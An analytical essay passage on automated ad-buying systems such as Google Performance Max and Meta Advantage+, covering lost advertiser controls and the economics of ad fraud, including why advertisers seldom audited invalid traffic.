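One Performance Max campaign can run on Google Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps, Discover and the Display Network, which places ads on other companies' sites. Suppose the shoe company enters a daily budget, a target of $20 per sale, some photographs and a list of past customers. Google's software uses the list as a hint about whom to look for, splits the budget among the channels and sets every bid. According to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*, the software can also write headlines from the text on the company's website and make videos from its photographs. If the company allows it, the software can send people to a page other than the one the company chose. Google warns that an automatically generated video may feature one product while the link leads to another.

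Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads* (2026) lists three conditions for Advantage+ status. The software must be free to divide one budget across the campaign, to look beyond the audience the buyer describes, and to use every placement. If a buyer excludes a single placement in one ad set (a group of ads within a campaign), the whole campaign loses its Advantage+ status. Giving several ad sets their own budgets has the same effect and also lowers the score Meta gives the campaign, according to Jon Loomer's guide for advertisers, *Advantage+ Campaign Creation*.

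| Setting | Campaign set up by hand | Advantage+ | Performance Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Firm limits on age, gender, interests and customer lists | A few firm limits; everything else is a suggestion | Mostly suggestions, with some demographic limits |
| Placement | Buyer picks or excludes each one | Exclusions only for the whole ad account | Google divides the budget among its channels |
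| Searches | Buyer picks the keywords | Does not apply | Buyer suggests themes and lists searches to avoid |
| Bid | Buyer can set a maximum | Software sets bids; a cap is optional | Software sets bids to meet a target cost or return |
| Budget | A separate amount for each audience or channel | One amount for the campaign | One amount for all channels |
| Wording and images | Buyer supplies the finished ad | Software may adapt the ad | Software may write text and make videos |

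Advertisers on Meta can still set firm limits such as location, minimum age and lists of people to exclude, according to Jon Loomer's *Does Meta’s Advantage+ Campaign Setup Impact Targeting Control?*. They can also cap their bids, though Meta recommends bidding without a cap.

### Google added controls

Advertisers complained for years that they couldn't see or control enough of what Performance Max did. One control they lacked was negative keywords, which keep an ad from appearing on chosen searches. Google began giving all advertisers campaign-level negative keywords in January 2025, as it announced in *Kick off 2025 with new Performance Max features* (Akabas, 2025). MediaPost's *Google Adds Negative Keywords To PMax Campaigns* presented the addition as a response to an ongoing complaint about transparency.

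That April Google promised a report of results by channel. *Channel performance and more reporting coming to Performance Max* (Akabas, 2025) called it "a top-requested feature." Advertisers at first had to apply for it through an account manager. Google also began to show the searches that had triggered the ads, in the same detail as in ordinary search campaigns. In August it added shared lists of negative keywords and more demographic targeting, and credited advertisers' feedback for the year's improvements (*Unlock more visibility and control in Performance Max*, Google, 2025). Advertisers can now also find and delete ad material that the software made from their web pages, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads Performance Max gets new controls, reporting, creative insights*.

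A buyer can't use the channel report to move money between channels, and Google warns against judging channels by their average cost per sale. Suppose $600 spent on search brings the shoe company 30 sales, at $20 each, and $400 spent on YouTube brings 10, at $40 each. Search looks twice as good. But if the next $100 would bring two sales on search and three on YouTube, it should go to YouTube. Google makes this argument in *Answering Your Top Questions About Performance Max*, and the reasoning is correct. But a buyer can't check whether it applies to their own campaign, because the report shows averages and only Google has estimates of how many sales the next $100 would bring.

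Both figures also count the sales that Google credits to the ads. Performance Max may advertise to people who search for the shoe company by name, and eBay's experiment suggests that many of them would have arrived anyway. If a $10,000 campaign gets credit for 500 sales, the reported cost is $20 per sale. If 300 of those sales came from searches for the company's name, and those buyers would have bought without an ad, each additional sale cost at least $50. Google lets advertisers exclude searches for their own brand, but they have to know about the problem and change the setting. It recommends brand exclusions over negative keywords because they also catch misspellings.

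Google can also add placements to a campaign without asking the advertiser. In November 2025 it added ads in Waze, its navigation app, to American campaigns that aim to bring people into shops. Google told these advertisers in *Access new inventory and channel performance reporting in Performance Max campaigns* (2025) that they needed no additional setup.

### Meta removed them

Meta has moved in the opposite direction. In January 2025 it stopped letting advertisers exclude people by detailed interests and behaviours, and claimed that campaigns performed 22% better without such exclusions. In October 2025 it began letting sales and leads campaigns, by default, spend up to 5% of their budget on each placement the buyer had excluded. A buyer who excluded four placements and missed the new setting could therefore spend up to 20% of the budget on them.

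Meta then began to remove placement exclusions. *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the plan on 20 August 2026, and some advertisers lost the setting within days. PPC Land (2026) cautioned that Meta had announced no general removal and that Meta's help pages still described manual selection. By November, *Meta Removes Placement Exclusions* (Nirav R., 2026), a marketing blog post, listed sales, leads, app promotion and engagement campaigns as having lost exclusions.

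As a substitute, Meta offers value rules, which raise or lower bids for chosen audiences or placements but can cut a bid by at most 90%. If the shoe company would normally bid $5 CPM, it can bid 50 cents for space in other companies' apps, but it can't bid nothing. It will then win the impressions that hardly anyone else wants, which may be the ones it was trying to avoid. Advertisers can still set firm exclusions and block particular publishers, but only for a whole ad account, so an agency that runs several clients through one account can't apply these exclusions to just one of them.

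Meta also withdrew a cap on the share of a campaign's budget that could go to existing customers, who might have bought anyway. PPC Land reported that the new structure has no equivalent. Meta's developer documentation describes a workaround in which the buyer creates two ad sets, one for existing customers with a spending limit and one that excludes them. This restores most of the control for buyers who know about it.

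Technology did not force Meta to drop exclusions. According to PPC Land, Microsoft introduced lists of up to 10,000 blocked websites in August 2025, and in December Amazon's DSP added more categories of content that advertisers can avoid.

OpenAI will retire another firm limit on ChatGPT ads, the maximum bid, on 1 January 2027 in favour of target costs, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Updates With Intelligent Bidding*. A $2 maximum bid caps the price of every click at $2, but with a $2 target some clicks can cost $5, and OpenAI warns that the average may also exceed the target.

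### How widely advertisers use them

More than a million advertisers used Performance Max by April 2025, according to Google's internal data. Meta's Advantage+ suite reached an annual revenue rate of $75 billion, or about $19 billion a quarter, in the second quarter of 2026, when Meta's total advertising revenue was $59.4 billion (MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI* (2026)). Advantage+ therefore accounted for a little under a third of Meta's ad sales. Its annual rate was about $20 billion at the end of 2024.

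Some of that growth may reflect a change in what Meta counts as an Advantage+ campaign. Since 2025 Meta has used a campaign's settings to determine whether it counts, and the automatic settings are now the default, so an advertiser who changes nothing can become an Advantage+ customer. All six large American social media companies now offer automated campaigns, according to EMARKETER's *Meta shifts campaign control from marketers to AI*.

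### Do automated campaigns perform better?

Meta claims that advertisers get cheaper results when its software picks the audience and placements. It launched Advantage+ shopping campaigns with a study of 15 A/B tests, in which the cost per purchase was 12% lower than in advertisers' usual campaigns. It also reports that automatic placements cut the cost per action by 11.7% on average. PPC Land notes that Meta has not published the sample size or dates for the second figure, or described the manual campaigns it used for comparison.

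Both figures count recorded purchases and other actions, whether or not the ads caused them. The 12% saving could also come partly from divergent delivery, because Meta's A/B tests can show each campaign to a different audience.

Independent evidence is limited. PPC Land cites one test with a control group, in which Advantage+ caused only 17% of the conversions that Meta's attribution reported. At that rate, a reported cost of $20 per sale would mean an actual cost of about $118. Gordon and colleagues found a factor of 1.33 for last-click credit on Meta's campaigns, which would raise the $20 to only about $27. But those campaigns ran before Advantage+ existed, and Meta's reports may credit ads that people saw without clicking. PPC Land doesn't name the advertiser or give the size of the test, so the 17% is best read as a warning that the gap can be very large, not as a typical result.

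Lunio, a click-protection vendor, found a higher rate of invalid clicks in Performance Max than in Google Search alone, according to Advanced Television. A higher rate is expected when a campaign buys search together with display and video, because those channels have higher rates. Lunio put the invalid rate at 5.21% for search, 12.02% for display and 20.62% for video. If a campaign got 60% of its clicks from search, 30% from display and 10% from video, the average would be about 8.8%, even if the software chose no worse within each channel than a person would.

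Lunio also surveyed 131 senior marketers in May 2026. Nearly 30% suspected that automated campaigns increased their exposure to invalid traffic (Advanced Television's *Survey* (2026)), but this figure measures opinion.

A more serious worry is that fake results can teach the software to buy more of them. Suppose the shoe company pays for newsletter sign-ups. Each one costs $5 from a real person and $1 from a bot in a junk app. A system that aims for cheap sign-ups will move money to the junk app. Tison, who works for a fraud-protection vendor, argues that this makes fraud more harmful in automated campaigns than in manual ones, although she accepts that automation has many advantages. Google's advice to advertisers points to the same weakness. It recommends verifying the people who fill in forms and reporting which leads became paying customers, so that the software learns from sales, which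 are much harder for bots to fake than sign-ups.

### Agents that set up campaigns

Companies are now automating the form as well. Google offers Ask Advisor, a test version of an assistant that analyses an account and suggests changes and new text. Meta put the AI agent Manus into its advertising software in February 2026. On 29 April, Meta released connectors that let outside agents, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, work in an advertiser's account, along with a tool that lets agents manage campaigns through typed commands. PPC Land reports that these agents can create campaigns as well as read results.

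A planner at the shoe company's agency could therefore ask Claude to set up a campaign, and Meta's software would choose the audience, placements and bids. Claude would replace the person who filled in the settings, but it would have no more control over individual ad purchases than that person had, and Advantage+ leaves few settings to fill in.

So far there is much more evidence of interest in ad-buying agents than of spending through them. In an Interactive Advertising Bureau survey cited by EMARKETER, 66% of American ad buyers planned to focus more on using agents to buy ads and run campaigns. PPC Land's accounts of Meta's connectors don't include how much money agents have spent through them. They also don't cover whether a person has to approve a new campaign before it runs, so an advertiser should check the approval rules before connecting an agent.

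### Seller, bidder and scorekeeper

Automated campaigns make the most sense for advertisers that never had a person buying their ads. A shop that spends $1,000 a month on ads and pays an agency 7% of that, the share in ISBA's audit, would pay $70. At $30 an hour, that covers a little over two hours of work a month, which is hardly enough to choose keywords, let alone adjust bids. According to PPC Land (2026), more than eight million advertisers, most of them small, use Meta's AI tools for making ads, double the number at the end of 2024.

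The platform also has much more information than an outside buyer. After Apple began restricting tracking between apps in April 2021, advertisers could see much less about who bought after seeing an ad. Meta can pool what it learns across millions of advertisers. Its newest system describes each ad by features such as the product's colour, style and brand, so it can compare a new shop's first ad with similar ads whose results it already has (AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs*). A person would need weeks of sales to learn as much. Meta says changes to its ranking system increased conversions on Facebook by 15.7% in the second quarter of 2026, though this is again its own count.

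The objection is that the same company sells the ad space, bids for it on the buyer's behalf and counts the resulting sales. An advertiser on the open web can compare the DSP's log with the exchange's, but Facebook has no second log to compare. Meta also gains when advertisers can't exclude placements, because each placement then has more bidders and sells for more.

Meta loses business if its ads stop working, and nothing here shows that its software bids against its customers' interests. But outsiders can't easily find errors in the results it reports. In August 2025 Samujjal Purkayastha, a former Meta product manager, alleged that the company had inflated the reported return on one type of shopping ad by 17% to 19% by counting shipping fees and taxes as revenue. Meta has not publicly resolved the allegation, according to PPC Land.

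Large advertisers can protect themselves by switching off ads in some regions and counting their own sales. This works badly for a shop with 40 orders a week, because ordinary variation of about six orders either way can hide the effect of the ads. Such a shop gains the most from letting software buy its ads, but it mostly has to accept the platform's count of what they achieved.

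## Why did advertisers accept the losses instead of bringing back human review?

A shop with 40 orders a week has little choice but to trust the software, but a company running a $1 million campaign can afford to have someone check part of what it buys. Yet before the ANA's 2023 study, only 8% of the companies it surveyed tracked their spending on made-for-advertising sites. Economists, senators and people in the trade have offered different explanations for this, most of which fit only part of what happened.

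### The purchases were too small to check

Advertisers stopped reviewing each purchase because an impression is worth less than half a cent, and even a five-second look costs more than that. But the low price does not fully explain why they accepted the losses, because they could still afford to check a sample of purchases.

Suppose the shoe company spends $1 million at a $4 CPM, which buys 250 million impressions, and picks 1,000 of them at random. An employee spends five minutes on each one, opening the page, comparing the seller's account with the publisher's ads.txt file and looking up the visitor's IP address. At $30 an hour, the cost is

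1,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 83 hours,

83 hours × $30 ≈ $2,500,

or 0.25% of the campaign. If 200 of the 1,000 impressions turn out to be worthless, the company can estimate that 20% of the campaign was worthless, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2.5 percentage points.

The margin of error depends on the size of the sample, so the same 83 hours of work would be enough for a $10 million campaign. A 20% fault rate costs the shoe company $200,000, and the check pays for itself if the company then avoids or recovers 1.25% of that loss.

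The calculation assumes that the company has log-level data, which many advertisers didn't have. Of the 67 that wanted to take part in the ANA's 2023 study, only 21 could get their logs, according to Fiducia. The ANA said the most common reason was that brands did not hold their own supply contracts that gave them rights to the data.

A person also can't spot every fault. An infected phone in somebody's home can leave the same record as its owner would, and a log may repeat a false site name from the bid request. If the employee recognises only half the faults, a true rate of 20% will look like 10%. The sample therefore gives only a minimum rate, but 10% would be reason enough to look further.

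### One mistake, repeated millions of times

The argument from tiny stakes also relies on treating each purchase as a separate decision. In an automated campaign, millions of purchases can follow from one rule, so if the rule is wrong, all of them are wrong in the same way. When a media buyer picks a bad site by hand, the next buyer may not repeat the mistake, but a DSP that overvalues a junk app will keep overvaluing it until somebody changes a setting.

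If that app takes 2% of the shoe company's impressions, the rule wastes $20,000 in total, though each purchase wastes only 0.4 cents. About 20 of the 1,000 sampled impressions will come from the app, and the employee can block it in a few minutes. Even an app with 0.3% of the impressions has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample at least once. Correlated errors do more damage than scattered ones, but they take less work to find and correct.

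A few hundred sites received nearly all the money spent on made-for-advertising sites, so a fairly short blocklist could remove most of the loss. Large advertisers appear to have cut this spending sharply after the ANA measured it.

Errors can also go unnoticed when advertisers share them. Many advertisers buy bot detection from the same few vendors, so a bot that one vendor misses goes undetected by all of that vendor's customers. An advertiser that compares its bot rate with other companies' rates will then find nothing unusual.

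### The price already allowed for the losses

At a Stanford event in March 2006, somebody asked Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, about click fraud, or fake clicks on ads that charge by the click. Schmidt said that if Google did nothing about it, advertisers would notice the bad clicks and pay less, so there was "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen." Ghosemajumder (2006), in *"Let click fraud happen"?*, replied for Google that a blogger had quoted Schmidt out of context, omitting his statements that click fraud was bad and that Google tried to eliminate it.

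The same reasoning applies to impressions. If the shoe company pays a $4 CPM and 20% of the traffic is invalid, a thousand real impressions cost

$4 ÷ 0.8 = $5.

If one source charges $4 and another with no invalid traffic charges $8 for the same number of impressions, the cheaper source is the better buy until half of its impressions are fake. An advertiser that knows about the fraud and dislikes it can therefore still be right to keep buying.

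The DSP can make the adjustment without identifying any bots. In the earlier example, it valued an impression at $8 CPM because one reader in 5,000 would buy shoes, and each sale was worth $40 to the company. If a fifth of the visitors from some source are bots that never buy anything, the DSP records one sale per 6,250 impressions there and lowers its valuation to $6.40 CPM.

Wilbur and Zhu, in *Click Fraud*, worked out when lower bids fully offset the losses from fake clicks. In their model, two advertisers compete for one search ad in a second-price auction. If both know that 20% of the clicks will be fake, both bid 20% less per click. The same advertiser wins and pays the same total as it would without fraud, so the search engine's revenue is also unchanged.

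The result changes if the advertisers don't know how much fraud to expect. When the two would profit about equally from the ad, the winner limits its budget in case the fraud is bad, and the search engine loses revenue. When one would profit far more than the other, it keeps buying however much fraud there is, and the search engine can gain from the fake clicks. The model hasn't been tested against data and covers only search ads, but it shows a weakness in Schmidt's argument, which requires buyers to know the fraud rate.

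Lower prices probably made up for part of the losses from invalid traffic, such as bots, but they don't explain why most advertisers didn't measure those losses. An advertiser can't tell whether a low price is a good deal without knowing how much of the traffic is invalid. If a shoe company pays $4 per thousand impressions and assumes that 20% are invalid, it expects to pay $5 per thousand real ones. If 60% are invalid, it pays $10, and a source that costs $8 per thousand real impressions would have been the better buy. The company could find the true rate by checking a sample. The demand-side platform (DSP), the software that bids for the advertiser, can also adjust its bids for invalid traffic, but only if the campaign aims for something bots can't fake, such as sales. Many advertisers instead asked their DSPs for low-priced viewable impressions, which bots can generate.

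### Who pays when the price adjusts

When buyers lower their bids to allow for fraud, honest publishers bear the loss. If 1,000 impressions sell for $4 and 200 of them are fake, the fraudsters collect 80 cents and the honest publishers collect $3.20, before fees. If buyers could identify the fakes, they would pay $5 per thousand for the 800 real impressions, and the honest publishers would collect the whole $4. The advertiser gets 800 real impressions for $4 in both cases, so the 80 cents comes from the publishers.

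Newspapers have tested how much ad space fraudsters sell in their names. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (Gordon, Jerath et al., 2019) describes how the Financial Times found fake space on its site for sale on 25 exchanges, with 30 times as much video space as the site really had. The Guardian bought video ads sold as being on its own site, and 72% were not. These tests covered video ads, which sell for high prices, so other kinds of ads may have had fewer fakes.

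Advertising prices can't compensate people outside the sale, and neither the buyer nor the seller has to account for the harm to them. An infected television box uses its owner's electricity and internet connection, and each bid request can send a visitor's details to dozens of companies.

Senators Mark Warner and Chuck Schumer argued that consumers would pay for fraud through higher prices (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Sens. Warner & Schumer Call on FTC to Protect Consumers*, 2016). That would be true of losses that advertisers fail to anticipate. If advertisers have already lowered their bids to allow for fraud, consumers are more likely to be affected because websites earn less and can publish less.

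### Advertisers could not see the losses

Marketers have worried about fake traffic for 20 years, so they did not accept the losses simply because they were unaware of the problem. In a 2006 survey of search advertising agencies that Wilbur and Zhu cite, 42% said they had been victims of click fraud, 21% said they hadn't and 38% didn't know. About a third were worried about click fraud but had not tracked it.

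In Lunio's May 2026 survey, 75.6% of marketers estimated that they lost more than 5% of their monthly performance budget to invalid traffic, according to Advanced Television. These are estimates from a vendor's survey, but they suggest that most of the marketers knew they were losing money. But in DoubleVerify's *Global Study* (2026), only 21% of advertisers used invalid traffic or fraud to judge how well their connected TV ads performed.

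Advertisers that bought verification had another reason not to check for fraud themselves. DoubleVerify reports fraud rates below 1% in the connected TV campaigns it protects and nearly 9% in unprotected ones. A marketing manager who sees a rate below 1% will reasonably think that somebody has already done the audit, although the rate counts only the fraud that the vendor's software detected. Senator Mark Warner told the FTC in 2025 that verification firms "serve as cover for the systemic failure" of others in the industry (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Pushes Federal Trade Commission, Justice Department to Address Rampant Fraud*, 2025).

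Learning about another company's losses does not seem to be enough to change what most advertisers buy. After the press reported that eBay had wasted money on search ads for its own name, the economists Simonov and Rao examined what other online retailers did on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Gordon, Jerath and colleagues report that 11% of the firms in a position like eBay's stopped buying such ads, while the other 89% continued. The number of experiments hardly changed, so the firms that stopped had apparently not tested their own ads first.

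JPMorgan Chase cut the list of sites where it advertised after a newspaper told the bank about one of its ads. Advertisers seem to act on losses that somebody has traced to their own campaigns, but few looked for such losses themselves.

### Intermediaries earned more from volume

DSPs and exchanges that charge a percentage of spending earn money on a fake impression unless somebody detects it, and agencies may collect rebates on it. These incentives suggest that they will be slow to remove fake impressions, as exchanges were with made-for-advertising sites.

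Economists disagree about how strong an incentive ad networks have to fight fraud. Wilbur and Zhu found conditions in which a search engine gains by allowing some fraud, and suggested that a neutral third party should audit its detection software. In *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets* (2008), which Google lists among its research publications, Mungamuru and Weis used a different model and concluded that ad networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. Both can be right, since a network can keep the fees from a little unnoticed fraud but loses customers if it lets in too much.

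According to Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, internal messages filed in a 2017 lawsuit indicated that after detecting fraud, Google took the fraudulent earnings back from publishers but had no system for returning the money to advertisers. Google's contracts with advertisers did not require it to offer refunds. This account relies on documents from a legal dispute and doesn't describe Google's current practice.

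Refund rules affect whether a sample is worth checking. The 200 bad impressions in the shoe company's sample cost 80 cents in total. If the seller refunds only the impressions that the company can prove were bad, the company spends $2,500 to recover 80 cents, and its only financial reason to check a sample is to improve future purchases. If the contract applied the sample's fault rate to the whole bill, the company could claim $200,000.

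*The Effect of Fraud Investigation Cost on Pay-Per-Click Advertising* starts from earlier research that found neither the firms selling clicks nor the advertisers can be induced to improve their fraud detection further. It considers letting a third party investigate disputed clicks instead.

Print advertisers used an outside auditor long before the web. Newspapers and magazines had exaggerated their circulation to raise ad prices, and the Audit Bureau of Circulations was set up to verify the figures. When Google agreed to pay $90 million to settle a click fraud lawsuit in 2006, many search advertisers thought they needed something similar, according to MediaPost's *Google Settles Click Fraud Lawsuit*.

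### Managers looked better without an audit

Advertisers' own employees also had reasons not to look into the losses. The law firm Reed Smith, which helped to draft the ANA's 2023 study, summarises one of the study's findings as "Advertisers prioritize cost over value." Managers whose bosses judge them on reach and CPM will look worse if they remove fake impressions.

Suppose the shoe company's manager finds a way to buy only the real impressions, which sell for $5 CPM once buyers can identify them.

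| $1 million campaign | With 20% fakes | Without fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Average CPM | $4 | $5 |
| Impressions in the report | 250 million | 200 million |
| Impressions shown to people | 200 million | 200 million |

The company reaches as many people as before, but the report shows a 25% higher price and 20% fewer impressions. The manager has also spent $2,500 to find out that the previous campaign wasted $200,000, and someone will have to explain that waste to the finance department.

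Gordon, Jerath and colleagues suggest that marketing managers may hire outside consultants so they can shift the blame if results are poor, and may present inflated figures when they have no good measure of what the ads caused. They consider this a likely source of inefficiency but do not measure how common it is. Unlike the price argument, though, this behaviour explains why a company would pass up a cheap check that could save it money.

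### Rivals might take the cheap reach

An advertiser that pays $8 per thousand clean impressions gets 125 million of them for $1 million. A rival that spends the same amount at the $4 source gets 200 million real ones along with the fakes. Advertisers could therefore all keep buying from the cheaper source for fear of falling behind, even if they all disliked the waste.

If that fear were justified, companies that pulled back should have lost sales. Procter & Gamble and Uber cut their spending heavily, and JPMorgan Chase stopped advertising on most of the sites it had used. The people who ran their marketing reported little harm, although none of the companies ran a controlled test. The danger is better established in search advertising. Gordon, Jerath and colleagues cite an experiment in which the car-shopping site Edmunds stopped buying ads on its own name and lost half of the traffic those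 ads had brought. Another study found that competitors could win customers from most online retailers that didn't buy ads on their own names.

These losses came from giving up ads that real people clicked. An advertiser that checks a sample keeps its full reach and may find more real people for the same money. Competition can therefore explain why companies kept buying cheap impressions, but it should have encouraged them to audit.

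### Legal pressure was weak

Prosecutors have charged people who run fraud schemes, such as Methbot and 3ve. Firms that sold the fake impressions or failed to detect them have faced much less pressure, and Senator Mark Warner has complained to the FTC about this for a decade.

In a 2016 letter, Senators Mark Warner and Chuck Schumer questioned whether voluntary oversight by the industry was enough. They weakened their case by citing a finding that bots made up as much as 98% of clicks on major platforms in one week, a figure that can't be typical if advertisers get measurable sales from those platforms.

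Warner wrote to the FTC again in October 2018, just after BuzzFeed News exposed a scheme involving more than 125 Android apps and websites. He accused Google and other large companies of "willful blindness," according to BuzzFeed News' *Sen. Mark Warner Is Pressing The FTC To Tackle Digital Ad Fraud*. The FTC's chairman, Joseph Simons, replied in November. By Warner's account, Simons seemed to suggest that the FTC's power over deceptive and unfair practices did not cover this conduct, and pointed to the agency's workshops and education campaigns. In December Warner answered that Congress had written that power broadly for exactly this purpose, and that Google had little financial incentive to remove fraud while it profited from selling more ads (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Presses FTC on Inadequate Response to Digital Ad Fraud* (2018)).

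Warner's March 2025 letters to the FTC and the Justice Department, sent after the Adalytics study of bots, were more specific. He asked the FTC to find out whether DSPs give verification vendors the visitor's user agent. Without it, a filter can't recognise a bot that identifies itself in that field. He asked the Justice Department whether vendors had broken the False Claims Act by charging the government for services they did not deliver. His office also compared an estimate of $7.4 billion in fraud in 2017 with the vendor estimate of $84 billion in 2023, but the two estimates come from different sources, so they are poor evidence that fraud grew.

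One reason for the FTC's reluctance may be that the direct victims of ad fraud are companies. AdExchanger's *Two Senators Just Noticed That Digital Ad Fraud Is Happening* noted in 2016 that ad fraud was more a business problem than a consumer issue, while the FTC's job was to protect consumers. The agency's recent interests partly fit that view. In September 2026 it was considering rules for platforms that run scammers' ads impersonating real organisations, and the victims of those ads are consumers (MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026)).

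The FTC can act on behalf of advertisers. Its April 2026 case against three agency groups rested partly on harm to the agencies' own clients (Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites*). It used antitrust law, which doesn't cover an exchange that carelessly sells fake impressions. Stronger enforcement might have changed what advertisers did by making refunds easier to win, but an advertiser that had its logs could have checked a sample without it.

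### Was the tolerance rational?

The technology writer John Battelle called click fraud a tax that advertisers would bear until it cost them more than the ads brought in (Battelle, 2006). On this view, an advertiser that earns a good return can ignore fake clicks, just as a shop accepts some theft because guarding every shelf would cost more.

These losses are comparable to theft from a shop, except that a shop can measure its losses by counting its stock. A campaign that costs $1 million and brings in $1.2 million of profit before the cost of the ads has earned a 20% return. If the company could have avoided $200,000 of useless spending, the same sales would have cost $800,000 and the return would have been 50%. A profitable campaign therefore doesn't show that the losses were worth accepting, because that depends on what it costs to find and remove them.

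If the shoe company can prevent half of the losses that a $2,500 sample reveals, the check pays for itself on a $1 million campaign when more than 0.5% of the spending is wasted. On a $10,000 campaign, more than half the money would have to be wasted, so a small advertiser is right to skip the check. Advertisers in the ANA's benchmark would also gain nothing from a check that found only the 0.1% their software already detects. But the software can't measure a much larger share of the ads they buy, and a person could at least look at the pages and apps where some of those ads ran.

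Large advertisers could reasonably accept a known amount of fraud in exchange for cheap ads. Their failure to measure the fraud is much harder to defend, because a first check would have cost a quarter of a percent of one campaign's budget. The agencies, exchanges and managers who could have ordered that check had the least to gain from its result.

Small advertisers could share the cost of a sample. A hundred of them spending $10,000 each through the same DSP together spend as much as the shoe company, and one sample of 1,000 impressions would cost each of them $25. The sample would measure the average fault rate across the group, and each advertiser would still have to trust whoever drew it.
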